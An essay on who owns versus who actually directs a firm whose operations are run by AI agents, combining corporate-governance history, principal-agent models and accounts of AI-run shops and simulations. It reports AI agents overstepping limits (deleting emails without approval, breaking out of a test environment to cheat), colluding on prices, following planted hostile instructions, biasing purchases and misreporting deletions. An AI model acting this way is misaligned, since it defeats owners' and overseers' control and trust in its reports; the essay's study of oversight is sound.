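# Who owns and who directs a firm run by AI agents

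## Owning a company and running it

An owner has a legal claim to a business and its profits, while whoever directs the business decides what its factories, vehicles and machines do from day to day. One person usually does both in a small workshop, but ownership and direction separated long ago in many large companies. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or machines, could now separate them even in a company with a single owner. This matters outside company law because public records show who owns a company much more clearly than they show who decides what it does.

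### From the shareholder to the machine

A company is a legal person, distinct from everyone who invests in it or works for it, and it has title to its factories. (Title means legally recognised ownership of an asset, or of the shares in the company that owns it.) In everyday speech, though, someone who holds all the shares in a company owns its factories. The economist Gardiner Means illustrated the difference with Henry Ford in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). Means wrote that Ford could point to the many factories he "owned", but in legal terms would have to say that he owned none. The factories belonged to a corporation, and Ford and his family owned its shares.

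In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), English judges said that a company is "a different person altogether" from its founding members, even where the same people manage the business and take the profits (quoted in Watson, 2021, *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*). Watson uses an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The carmaker Peugeot owns factories, machinery and showrooms, and it would still exist if it dismissed every manager and its investors sold every share.

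The police can arrest a shareholder who walks onto the company's land without permission, as Business Law Today's *It's the End of Corporate Law as We Know It* points out. Even a shareholder who owns every share does not own the company's property or its legal claims. In *Wingate v. Hajdik* (Texas Supreme Court, 1990), the plaintiff, who was the sole shareholder according to Justice Hecht's opinion, sued a former shareholder for taking the company's assets. The court held that the claim belonged to the company. A shareholder who wants to recover money personally has to prove a personal injury.

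So a shareholder controls the company's machines only through other people. Shares usually carry votes, which shareholders use to elect a board of directors. The board manages the company and appoints its officers, such as a chief executive, and the officers hire the people who sign contracts, order steel and run the lathes. Company lawyers call anyone who acts for the company its "agent", an older use of the word that has nothing to do with software. A shareholder's influence can weaken at any of these steps, and the best-known study of the subject found that it weakened at the election of the board.

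### What Berle and Means counted

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that people who put their wealth into a big corporation give up their position as independent owners and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

Means did the counting behind the book himself and had published it the year before. He divided ownership into interests in a business, meaning that the owner expects to benefit from it, and powers over it. Different people can hold the two. For example, a child who inherits a firm has a large interest in it but almost no power over it, while the child's guardian has the power and little interest. Means used "control" for the major powers and distinguished it from "management", the work of running the business. To find out who had control, he asked who could actually select all or most of the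 board of directors.

Means asked that question about the 200 largest American corporations outside finance as of the end of 1929. They were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, and by his preliminary estimate they held 47.7% of the assets of all such corporations. The table combines his percentages of wealth with the company counts from the 1932 book. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) sets out those counts. They include half companies because Means treated a firm as two companies of half the size when two groups shared control of it.

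| Type of control | Who could select the board | Companies | Share of the 200 firms' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A person or small group with nearly all the shares | 12 | 4% |
| Majority ownership | A person or small group with more than half the shares | 10 | 2% |
| Legal device | A group with a small investment but most of the votes | 41 | 22% |
| Minority control | A holder of a large block, roughly 20% or more, who could attract other votes | 46½ | 14% |
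| Management control | The existing managers, since nobody held a large enough block | 88½ | 58% |
| Receivership | Nobody in the usual sense, as a receiver had taken over | 2 | Negligible |

The most common legal device was the pyramid. A person buys just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third. The person then controls the second company with a stake worth little more than a quarter of it, and each further level halves that figure again. The Van Sweringen brothers used such a pyramid, with large minority holdings instead of majorities at some levels, to control eight major railroads with over two billion dollars of assets on an investment of less than twenty million.

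Managers could control a company without a legal device and with almost none of its stock. At the end of 1929, the Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together had 2.7%. No director or officer held even 0.1%. Means attributed the managers' control to the way shareholders voted. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote that made no difference, or sign a proxy, a form that passed the vote to a committee. The managers picked the committee and the committee elected the board, so the managers could all but name their own successors. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

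Small shareholders had little reason to resist, because each had too little at stake to make close attention to the firm worthwhile. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls this attitude "rationally apathetic". Even a very large shareholder could struggle to control the managers. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana and had long dominated the company, but when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused. Stewart also denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next annual election of directors, in 1929, so Rockefeller had to canvass the other shareholders at his own considerable expense. He won with 59% of the outstanding votes, but Means wondered whether a man with less money and prestige would have won.

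The numbers are only moderately reliable. Means had reasonably firm information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on press reports, inference and "street knowledge" for others. Cheffins and Bank point out that only 21 of the firms classed as management-controlled met the book's own plain test, that no shareholder held 20% of the votes. For the rest, Berle and Means presumed that managers were in control, or found that the main shareholder was itself a company under management control.

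The recounts that Cheffins and Bank collect also disagree with one another. A federal committee reported in 1940 that only 61 of the 200 largest firms lacked a centre of control and that families controlled 77. The economist Robert Gordon re-examined the committee's evidence in 1945 and concluded that compact groups of shareholders controlled probably fewer than a third of the 176 companies he thought relevant. Robert Larner, using figures for 1963, found no controlling holder in 85% of the top 200. The pattern looks different outside the United States. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), a study of 27 wealthy economies, found relatively few large firms without a dominant shareholder except where the law protected investors very well. Families or the state usually had control.

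Relying on the 44% or 58% figure would therefore be unwise. The account of how owners lose control is more reliable because it depends on how voting works and can be checked firm by firm.

### When AI agents run the operations

On Means's test, a company with one shareholder is the easy case. It belongs in the top row of the table, next to Ford, because the person with the interests can also choose the board. If AI agents run the company's operations, the owner may still choose the board, or be the board, and decide very little. The gap has opened further down the chain, between the boardroom and the machines. (Economists have a related distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective power over the decision.)

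*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) takes from a standard textbook the classic definition of AI agents as programs that work autonomously, perceive their surroundings, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Such a model only returns text on its own, so developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop with other software. The software gives the model a goal, some current information and a list of permitted actions. The model returns the name of one action, such as a search of the stock records. The software carries it out and sends the result back to the model, which selects the next action, and so on until the task is finished. An agent can make purchases if the software has access to a company's bank account, or drive a vehicle if the software is connected to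 its controls.

Kolt describes a start-up founder who uses three agents instead of hiring a first team. One gathers market data from websites, another searches patent databases for a product idea, and the third prepares forecasts for investors. After the founder's first instructions, they work without human oversight. Besides office work like this, a company that makes and moves goods could also hand over buying materials, scheduling machines, setting prices, dispatching vehicles and deciding when to stop equipment for repair.

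In a hypothetical company, one woman owns all the shares and is the sole director, a position that company law commonly requires a human to hold. The company owns a factory that makes machine parts, 200 autonomous trucks and a grid battery, which stores electricity when it is cheap and sells it back when it is expensive. Agents built on another company's AI model make about 20,000 operating decisions a day. About 12,000 of these concern the trucks' loads, routes and charging, or 60 per truck. Nearly 300 concern the battery, one every five minutes. The rest are orders for steel, quotations to customers, machine settings and repairs.

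Most of these decisions are dull, and they are connected. Say that while the owner is asleep, a sensor on a milling machine picks up an unusual vibration. The maintenance agent books a four-hour stop for that night. The scheduling agent moves two jobs to other machines and delays a third until morning, so the dispatch agent sends the truck meant for that job to collect steel instead. The pricing agent quotes a longer delivery time on new orders for the same part. The factory will now draw less power overnight, so the battery's agent sells the surplus.

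She could not have checked it all in any case, because even eight hours of doing nothing else would give her less than a second and a half for each of the day's decisions. She can set targets, read summaries and look into whatever seems odd, and a conscientious owner might control the firm fairly closely this way. She might also do almost nothing beyond approving a monthly report. In that case she is a nominal owner, who holds title to the firm but has little effect on what it does. Someone or something else then has de facto direction of the firm, which means actually deciding what its assets do, whatever the legal papers say.

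An owner with 400 employees also leaves most decisions to other people, so the amount of delegation is not new. Watson goes further and argues that companies have operated separately from human beings since the seventeenth century, when the board of the English East India Company came to act for the shareholders' capital rather than for the shareholders. In her view, artificial control of an artificial person is less radical than it looks. This is persuasive as an account of what a company is in law, but the East India Company's directors, clerks and captains were all people. A human dispatcher who gets a strange order can query it, refuse it or tell someone outside the company. Whether an AI agent does any of these depends on its training and instructions. Human employees also each use their own judgement, whereas the invented company uses one supplier's model in every role, so a single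 change to the model could alter thousands of decisions on the same day.

### Capacity that changes its purpose

Berle and Means worried chiefly about shareholders. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) shows that they saw the central danger as self-dealing, in which the people in control divert the company's money to themselves. It also shows that most later research dealt with ways managers fail investors. But Berle and Means also feared the corporation's power. Their 1932 book ended with the claim, quoted in Tsuk's *From Pluralism to Individualism*, that the corporation had gathered enough economic power to compete with the modern state on equal terms. Mizruchi's *Berle and Means revisited* (2004) likewise stresses their alarm at managers who had escaped pressure from the public as well as from stockholders.

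The worry about firms run by AI agents belongs with that second fear. In a fast-growing economy, productive capacity could shift to a dangerous purpose without any change in the ownership records. Many of the machines that cut tractor parts in the invented factory could also cut weapon parts. The change might begin with an intruder who has gained access to the agents' instructions, with the company that supplies the model, or with agents that pursue a goal nobody meant to give them. A customer might also bring it about through a series of ordinary-looking orders. A plant that doubled its output and took on unfamiliar work would attract notice in a slow economy, but it might not where hundreds of plants were doing the same.

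All this is conjecture, but it would require no forged document or secret sale. The owner might even grow richer and so have little reason to ask questions. A standing system for gathering signs of a dangerous buildup early enough for others to respond would detect no change if it relied on the share register and the title deeds, because they would list the same woman and the same company as the year before.

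## What it means to direct a firm

Someone who "controls" a firm may hold title to it, have the right to decide what it does, actually make the decisions, or be able to stop and reverse decisions that others make. In a firm run by AI agents, a different party may fill each of these roles.

### Four meanings of control

Suppose the dispatch agent in the invented company sends a truck to collect steel at two in the morning. The company holds title to the truck, and the owner holds title to the company's shares. As sole director, she also has formal authority to send the truck somewhere else, but she is asleep, and the dispatch agent made the decision. Override, a human's working ability to stop or reverse what the agents do, belongs to whoever can get a command through to the truck at that hour. That may be the owner, if her password works and the software ranks her command above the agent's.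 It may also be an engineer at the software supplier who is able to stop the truck without having the right to do so.

Each of these can help someone get de facto direction, but none is quite the same thing. A party has de facto direction of an asset to the extent that its aims determine what the asset does, so that if the party had wanted something else, the asset would have done something else. A taxi passenger who gives an address chooses none of the turns, yet the taxi goes where the passenger wants. If the driver ignores the address and drives home, the driver is directing the taxi, even though the passenger has the right to name the destination.

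Direction comes in degrees and can cover some matters but not others. For example, the owner may decide what a factory makes, while the agents decide when to make it and which truck takes it away.

Sociologists have long studied the gap between having the right to give orders and having them obeyed. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on Max Weber to separate the probability that people will obey a command from the formal right to issue it. Weber also noticed that officials in a bureaucracy own none of its equipment but can still have substantial control over it. Two economists later turned that observation into a model, which shows how an owner can keep the right to decide while others in effect make nearly all the decisions.

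### The owner who knows less than her agents

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a boss who can always overrule a subordinate. They argue that she will choose not to if the subordinate knows much more than she does and has objectives that do not conflict too much with hers. The subordinate then has real authority.

In the model, a principal (here the owner) and an agent (for Aghion and Tirole, a human employee such as a division manager) have several projects to choose from that look identical at first. Each project would bring the owner some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. At least one project is bad enough for the owner, and at least one bad enough for the agent, that neither would choose blindly. They investigate separately. With probability E the owner learns what every project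 would bring, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more work than the last. The agent then makes a recommendation and the owner chooses.

If the owner knows the projects' payoffs, she chooses the one she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows them, she approves the one he likes best, because on average it benefits her, and one she chose herself could be disastrous. If neither knows them, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the owner knows the payoffs and e is the probability that the agent does.

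Say that E is 0.02 and e is 0.95. These numbers are illustrative and describe no real firm.

| Who knows the payoffs | Probability | Whose choice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and agent | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | The owner's |
| Owner only | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | The owner's |
| Agent only | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | The agent's |
| Neither | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | Nobody's, and no project goes ahead |

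The owner could lawfully reject every recommendation. Her own choice nevertheless prevails 2% of the time and the agent's 93%.

She may be quite happy with this. Aghion and Tirole write B for the profit from the owner's favourite project and use a congruence parameter, α, for the share of B that she gets on average when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead. Before she pays for her own investigation, she can expect

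EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With α at 0.9, again only for illustration, that comes to 0.02B + 0.838B, or about 86% of the best possible profit. A second owner, whose agents never find out anything, could investigate enough to know the payoffs 86% of the time. Under the formula she would also earn 86% of B, but she would make every decision herself. Apart from the time she spends investigating, the two firms would have the same results, so good results don't show who directs a firm.

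An owner who looks only at profit can also miss a change of purpose. In the model, α compares amounts of money and does not measure what the machines produce. If the agents switched the milling machines from tractor parts to weapon parts at the same margin, α would stay at 0.9 and the owner's income would not change, even though she might have refused the work if asked.

The model also predicts how much effort the owner will put into learning the payoffs. She gets B when she knows them and αeB on average when she does not, so the gain from knowing is (1 − αe)B. With the numbers above, that is 0.145B. If the agents improve until α and e are both 0.99, the gain falls to 0.02B, about a seventh as much. An owner who weighs her time sensibly will therefore check good agents less than bad ones. The risk is that the agents may change after she has stopped checking, and she is unlikely to notice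 unless profit falls.

Some of Aghion and Tirole's model does not carry over to AI agents. In the model, an employee searches harder when the boss interferes less, because his effort pays off only if his own choice goes through. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm will somewhat overload its bosses so that employees believe they won't interfere. AI agents don't need this encouragement. Athey, Bryan and Gans built a model on this contrast in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a principal may let a human decide, even though the AI's choice would be better aligned, to keep the human making an effort. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the vocabulary of delegation transfers cleanly to AI agents, but that principal-agent theory was designed for parties who maximise their own utility under contracts. A forum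 post, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, says that principal-agent models are brittle and rarely consider a weak principal with a more capable agent.

So it would be a mistake to use the 1997 equations to work out how much authority to give an AI system. The 1997 account of how a decision moves to whoever has the information requires only that the owner keeps the final say, knows little, and generally does better by approving what is proposed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the account in this way to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

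### What two hours of reading would cover

A real owner's time limits which values of E she can choose. Suppose the owner of the invented company spends two hours a day reviewing her agents' work, at one minute per decision. She gets through 120 of the day's 20,000 decisions, or 0.6%. Reviewing them all at that pace would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A minute may not be enough to learn whether a repair was necessary or a quotation was wise, so 0.6% is a generous estimate of how often she knows what the agents know.

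Sampling gives her a better chance of catching misuse than the percentage suggests. Suppose the agents misuse ten truck journeys a day. A random daily sample of 120 decisions has only about a 6% chance of including one of them on any given day, but about an 84% chance over thirty days. This helps only if she recognises the misuse when she sees it. A trip to collect steel looks the same whether the steel will become a plough or a gun barrel, and the difference may be visible only across a few hundred decisions taken together.

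The need for quick decisions also makes it harder for her to direct the firm. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a project loses its value, the less carefully the boss will check it, and that a boss who trusts the agent enough will approve without checking at all. If an owner insisted on approving each of the battery agent's decisions, the price would often be gone by the time she approved.

She could read summaries instead, but if the agents write them, they also select what she learns. Their reports can also be wrong without any deceit. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory and then told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session.

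A second set of agents could check the first, though the owner would then need some reason to rely on the checkers. Nor is it clear how far more human reviewers would help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents that one human expert can oversee, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, as something that researchers still have to establish. (Measured evidence on how people review agents in practice belongs with the record of real deployments.)

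### The owner who can dismiss her agents

One good objection is that an owner who sets the agents' goals and can switch them off still directs the firm, however few of its decisions she reads. Nobody thinks a factory owner has lost control because she has never chosen a drill bit. She told the manager what the factory was for, and the manager knows she can fire him.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, give the objection some support. They assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top even if the organisation chart suggests otherwise. Subordinates can hold decision rights only informally, through an understanding that lasts because both sides gain from keeping it. In that sense, the boss can take back the agents' authority.

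The objection is right about many firms, but it depends on facts that the right to dismiss does not guarantee, such as the goal being narrow enough to limit what the firm does. "Make parts for farm machinery, sell them to these forty customers, and earn as much as possible" lets the agents choose the drill bits but rules out making guns, while "Earn as much as possible" rules out very little. An owner who gives only the second instruction leaves the agents to decide what her factory is for, even if they obey her perfectly.

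Dismissal also works differently for AI agents. A human manager may behave well because he fears losing his job, so the power to fire him has an effect even when nobody uses it. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no income, reputation or freedom to lose. An owner can switch them off, but the threat of doing so does not influence their behavior beforehand in the same way. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

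Using the power can also be expensive. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the agent may start work without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. She steps in only if she would lose more by letting the work continue. Suppose that switching to other agents would cost the invented company $3 million in lost orders and idle machines. A rational owner would put up with any diversion that cost her less than $3 million. If the diversion harmed other people and made money for her, she would have no financial reason to step in.

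Rockefeller showed that he had the power to remove Colonel Stewart by using it and winning. An owner's power to dismiss AI agents needs the same kind of proof. She has to notice a reason to dismiss them, be able to bear the consequences, and succeed when she tries.

### Tests for who directs

The test closest to the definition is whether the factory, trucks and battery would do something different if the owner wanted them to. She can run a small version of it, for example by ordering the agents to park ten named trucks on Tuesday afternoon and then counting the trucks in the yard. Counting them is better than reading the agents' report, for the reason that the deleted names illustrate. A successful trial does not prove that the agents would obey a larger or less welcome order, so she should occasionally try one that costs the firm some money. An investigator can apply the same test to other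 people. If the trucks would move because the software supplier wanted them to, the supplier partly directs them.

Another test is to list everyone who can change the agents' instructions. The list is usually longer than the owner expects. According to Cheong and colleagues, the company that trains the model sets its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A host runs the model on its own computers under its own policies. An agent developer or platform adds software with standing instructions and tools. Suppliers of tools and data affect what the agent can do and see, and the user adds a request last. Users cannot see or change most of these layers. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, notes that developers' instructions override users' for safety and security reasons.

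The owner may not even decide how much freedom an agent has. Some agents pause for approval before every action, and others complete a whole job unsupervised. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, describe this as a design choice that the developer, the deployer (whoever puts the agent into service) or the user may make. *The Authority Resolution Framework* goes further, arguing that the main gap between formal authority and actual obedience now lies with whoever designs and configures the agents. That seems right for a firm that buys its agents ready-made. A firm that runs its own copy of a model and writes its own instructions holds some of that power itself, although it still depends on whoever trained the model.

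An investigator should also ask whether anyone has used the override, and whether it worked. In February 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox, even though she had the right to decide and had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. For trucks and machine tools, the useful record would include how long the stop took and whether another agent restarted the work.

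The number of times an owner overrides her agents is limited evidence of who directs the firm. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the boss to reject. They also distinguish a boss who approves a poor decision in ignorance from one who knows it is poor but lets it pass because it is minor. So a firm with no overrides in a year may have an owner who never checks decisions, an owner who checks them but lets minor mistakes pass, or agents that already do what she wants. A deliberate trial is needed to distinguish these cases.

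The remaining test is how hard it would be to replace the agents. The owner would have to pay a new supplier, and would lose output during the change and anything the old agents had learned about customers and machines that nobody wrote down. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that a user depends more on an agent as it serves the user better, so replacement may be hardest where the owner is most satisfied. New copies of the same model from the same supplier would not count as a replacement if the model or the supplier was the problem.

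Aghion and Tirole mention another sign of who makes a decision, which is whom people try to win over. Outsiders can sometimes see this without access to the firm. A steel salesman, for example, flatters the person who decides on the steel order. If steel sellers start writing their offers for the AI purchasing agent, or paying its developer for favourable treatment, they believe the agent decides. Stocker and Lehr think that companies may redirect advertising money from websites to AI development for much the same reason.

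### Four cases of the same firm

In each of the four cases below, the same woman owns every share of the invented company and is its sole director, but the company can pass or fail these tests in several ways.

| Case | If the owner wanted something else | Who can change what the agents pursue | The owner's override | Who has de facto direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner gives orders and the agents follow them | The assets would do it | The owner | She has used it and it worked | The owner |
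| 2. The owner approves unread, but the agents pursue her stated aim | The assets would do it once she changed the aim | The owner | Untried | The owner over the firm's purpose, the agents over its operations |
| 3. An outsider changes what the agents pursue | Little would change without the outsider | The outsider | It may fail, or she may see no reason to use it | The outsider |
| 4. The agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them | Little would change | Perhaps nobody | It may fail, or she may see no reason to use it | The agents |

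**Case 1.** The owner cannot give a separate order for each of 20,000 decisions a day, so she has to give standing orders. She might order that the factory serve only makers of farm machinery, or that trucks carry only goods on an approved list. One such order can settle thousands of decisions, so she can direct the firm closely without reading many of them. She still has to check that the agents comply. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that even leading models miss instructions when a task has many constraints. Replacing the agents should be comparatively easy in this case, because she can give new ones the same written orders.

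**Case 2.** This owner is close to the one in the model, whose choice prevailed 2% of the time. Her approvals add nothing, because she would have approved almost any proposal. She still directs what the firm is for if her aim is specific and the agents would respond if she changed it. If her aim is only to earn money, she decides so little that she is nearly a nominal owner. Her position depends on the agents continuing to pursue her aim, and she has no good way of noticing if they stop.

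**Case 3.** The outsider might be the model's developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are "shadow principals" of those agents. An agent purportedly acts for its user, while its developer has what Lee calls a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over its actions. In her view, today's agency law, the law of people who act on behalf of others, has no adequate tools for such a party. Stocker and Lehr had used the same term a few months earlier for a wider group that includes model providers and advertisers, and they warn that users may operate agents under an illusion of exclusive control. (UK company law has a similar-sounding category, the shadow director, on whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to act.)

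Lee's word "incomplete" matters because every developer has some standing influence, and most of it falls well short of running the customer's business. A developer whose model refuses to design weapons has a veto over one kind of work, much as a lender may forbid a borrower to sell its factory. The invented company falls under case 3 when an outsider's influence changes the goals its assets are used for. A milder version might begin in purchasing. Cheong and colleagues report a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, using omission and biased framing without explicit lies. A purchasing agent that behaved like this could move the company's steel orders to a favoured supplier, and each order would look normal.

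The outsider could also be someone who has obtained the owner's credentials, or who can direct the agents without them. Cheong and colleagues also describe agents that gave admin access to a person with a copied display name, and agents that followed hostile instructions planted in a document outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and removed users. The remedy depends on who the outsider is. Changing the passwords would shut out a thief but would not affect the developer. Switching to a new supplier would remove the developer's influence, but the thief might still have a working login.

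In **Case 4**, an "aim" means whatever result the agents' decisions consistently produce, whether or not anything inside them resembles wanting it. Such an aim could come from training that rewarded slightly the wrong thing. The sources disagree about how seriously to take this possibility. *The Authority Resolution Framework* holds that an agent optimises whatever objective people configure it to pursue and has no interest of its own in gathering authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* holds that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that their goals may still differ from their users' in undesirable ways.

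Tests give the cautious view some support. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Both are evidence that agents can use means nobody authorised. They are weaker evidence for case 4, in which agents run a business for months towards an end nobody chose, and no source describes such a firm.

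If it did happen, rewriting the instructions might not help, because the unwanted aim would not have come from them. The owner would need a different model, or humans who could run the machines without one.

Cases 2, 3 and 4 could look identical to the owner for a long time, with the same monthly report, the same unread approvals and perhaps the same profit. If the agents refused the parking order, that would help to distinguish case 2 from the others, but a sensible outsider would let them obey it. Telling case 3 from case 4 requires records of who changed which layer of the agents' software and when. Cheong and colleagues note that today's systems keep such records mainly for finding bugs. The developer or the host would hold many of these records, and in case 3 one of those companies may be the outsider.

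## How far AI agents run businesses and physical assets today

No published case matches the invented company, where AI agents run the factory, trucks and battery. Agents with wide discretion have run a few small shops, mostly at a loss and with the owner's staff close by. Some factories, driverless cars and grid batteries operate with very few people, but their software makes a much narrower range of decisions.

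### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. It also acted as the wholesaler, but did not make this clear to Claudius.

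Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into a nonexistent account. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they were nearly all of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

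None of this threatened Anthropic's control of the shop. A person had to carry every item to the refrigerator, so Andon Labs could have stopped any order by not delivering it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a later phase with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay for anything itself, so it always had to check with a human before buying.

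Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes Cash's poor record to the fact that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. An owner who plans to have one set of agents check another could face the same problem.

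The overseers once had to take back control of the business and restore Cash as chief executive. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that the colleague, Mihir, was the actual chief executive. On another occasion, both agents were ready to agree a January price for a large amount of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic describes individual interventions but gives no total. It concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers.

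People outside Anthropic exploited the agents more easily. Futurism reports that in a test in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### Profit in a simulation

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where there is no property to own and nobody needs to step in. In the current version, described on Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive and some customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

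The latest results, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), come from a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that none of them should charge less than a set amount, then undercut that amount before long. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with the most money, $11,182.

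Real competitors who agreed on a minimum price would usually be breaking the law. An owner who looked only at the final balance would see a good year and would not learn about the agreement.

### Luna's shop and Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a physical shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. An agent called Luna, which uses Claude models, manages it. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the shop's name, look, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff after about 20 interviews with its camera off. It also handles the banking, bookkeeping, security cameras and staff rota, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

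Luna legally owns nothing, although the shop's website, Andon Market, has called the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its owner. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the shop as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs wholly owns. Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

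Andon Labs, rather than Luna, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has described its businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

People still did much of the deciding when Luna first dismissed a worker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Andon Labs had the formal authority and much of the real authority in this case, because its staff had noticed what Luna had lost track of.

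Andon Labs can intervene at any time. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then write to Luna on Slack. Etailment reports that the lab has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, said humans always supervise high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*.

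People give less attention to everyday decisions. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, Luna makes dozens of these a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. An agent's own account of its independence is weak evidence, but the number is plausible for a small shop. One person spending a minute on each decision could read a day's worth in an hour or two.

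After five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, but Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 drop in the budget. If the budget fell by that much while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000. Rent for five months was $37,500, and etailment estimates that the AI model cost another $20,000. That would leave $2,500 for wages and stock, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from elsewhere.

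Andon Labs' second business of 2026, a café in Stockholm, began operating on 18 April under an AI agent called Mona. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) lists ordering, finances, supplier contracts and the menu among Mona's tasks, while people make the coffee. Mona started with just over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left, with much of the money spent on setup.

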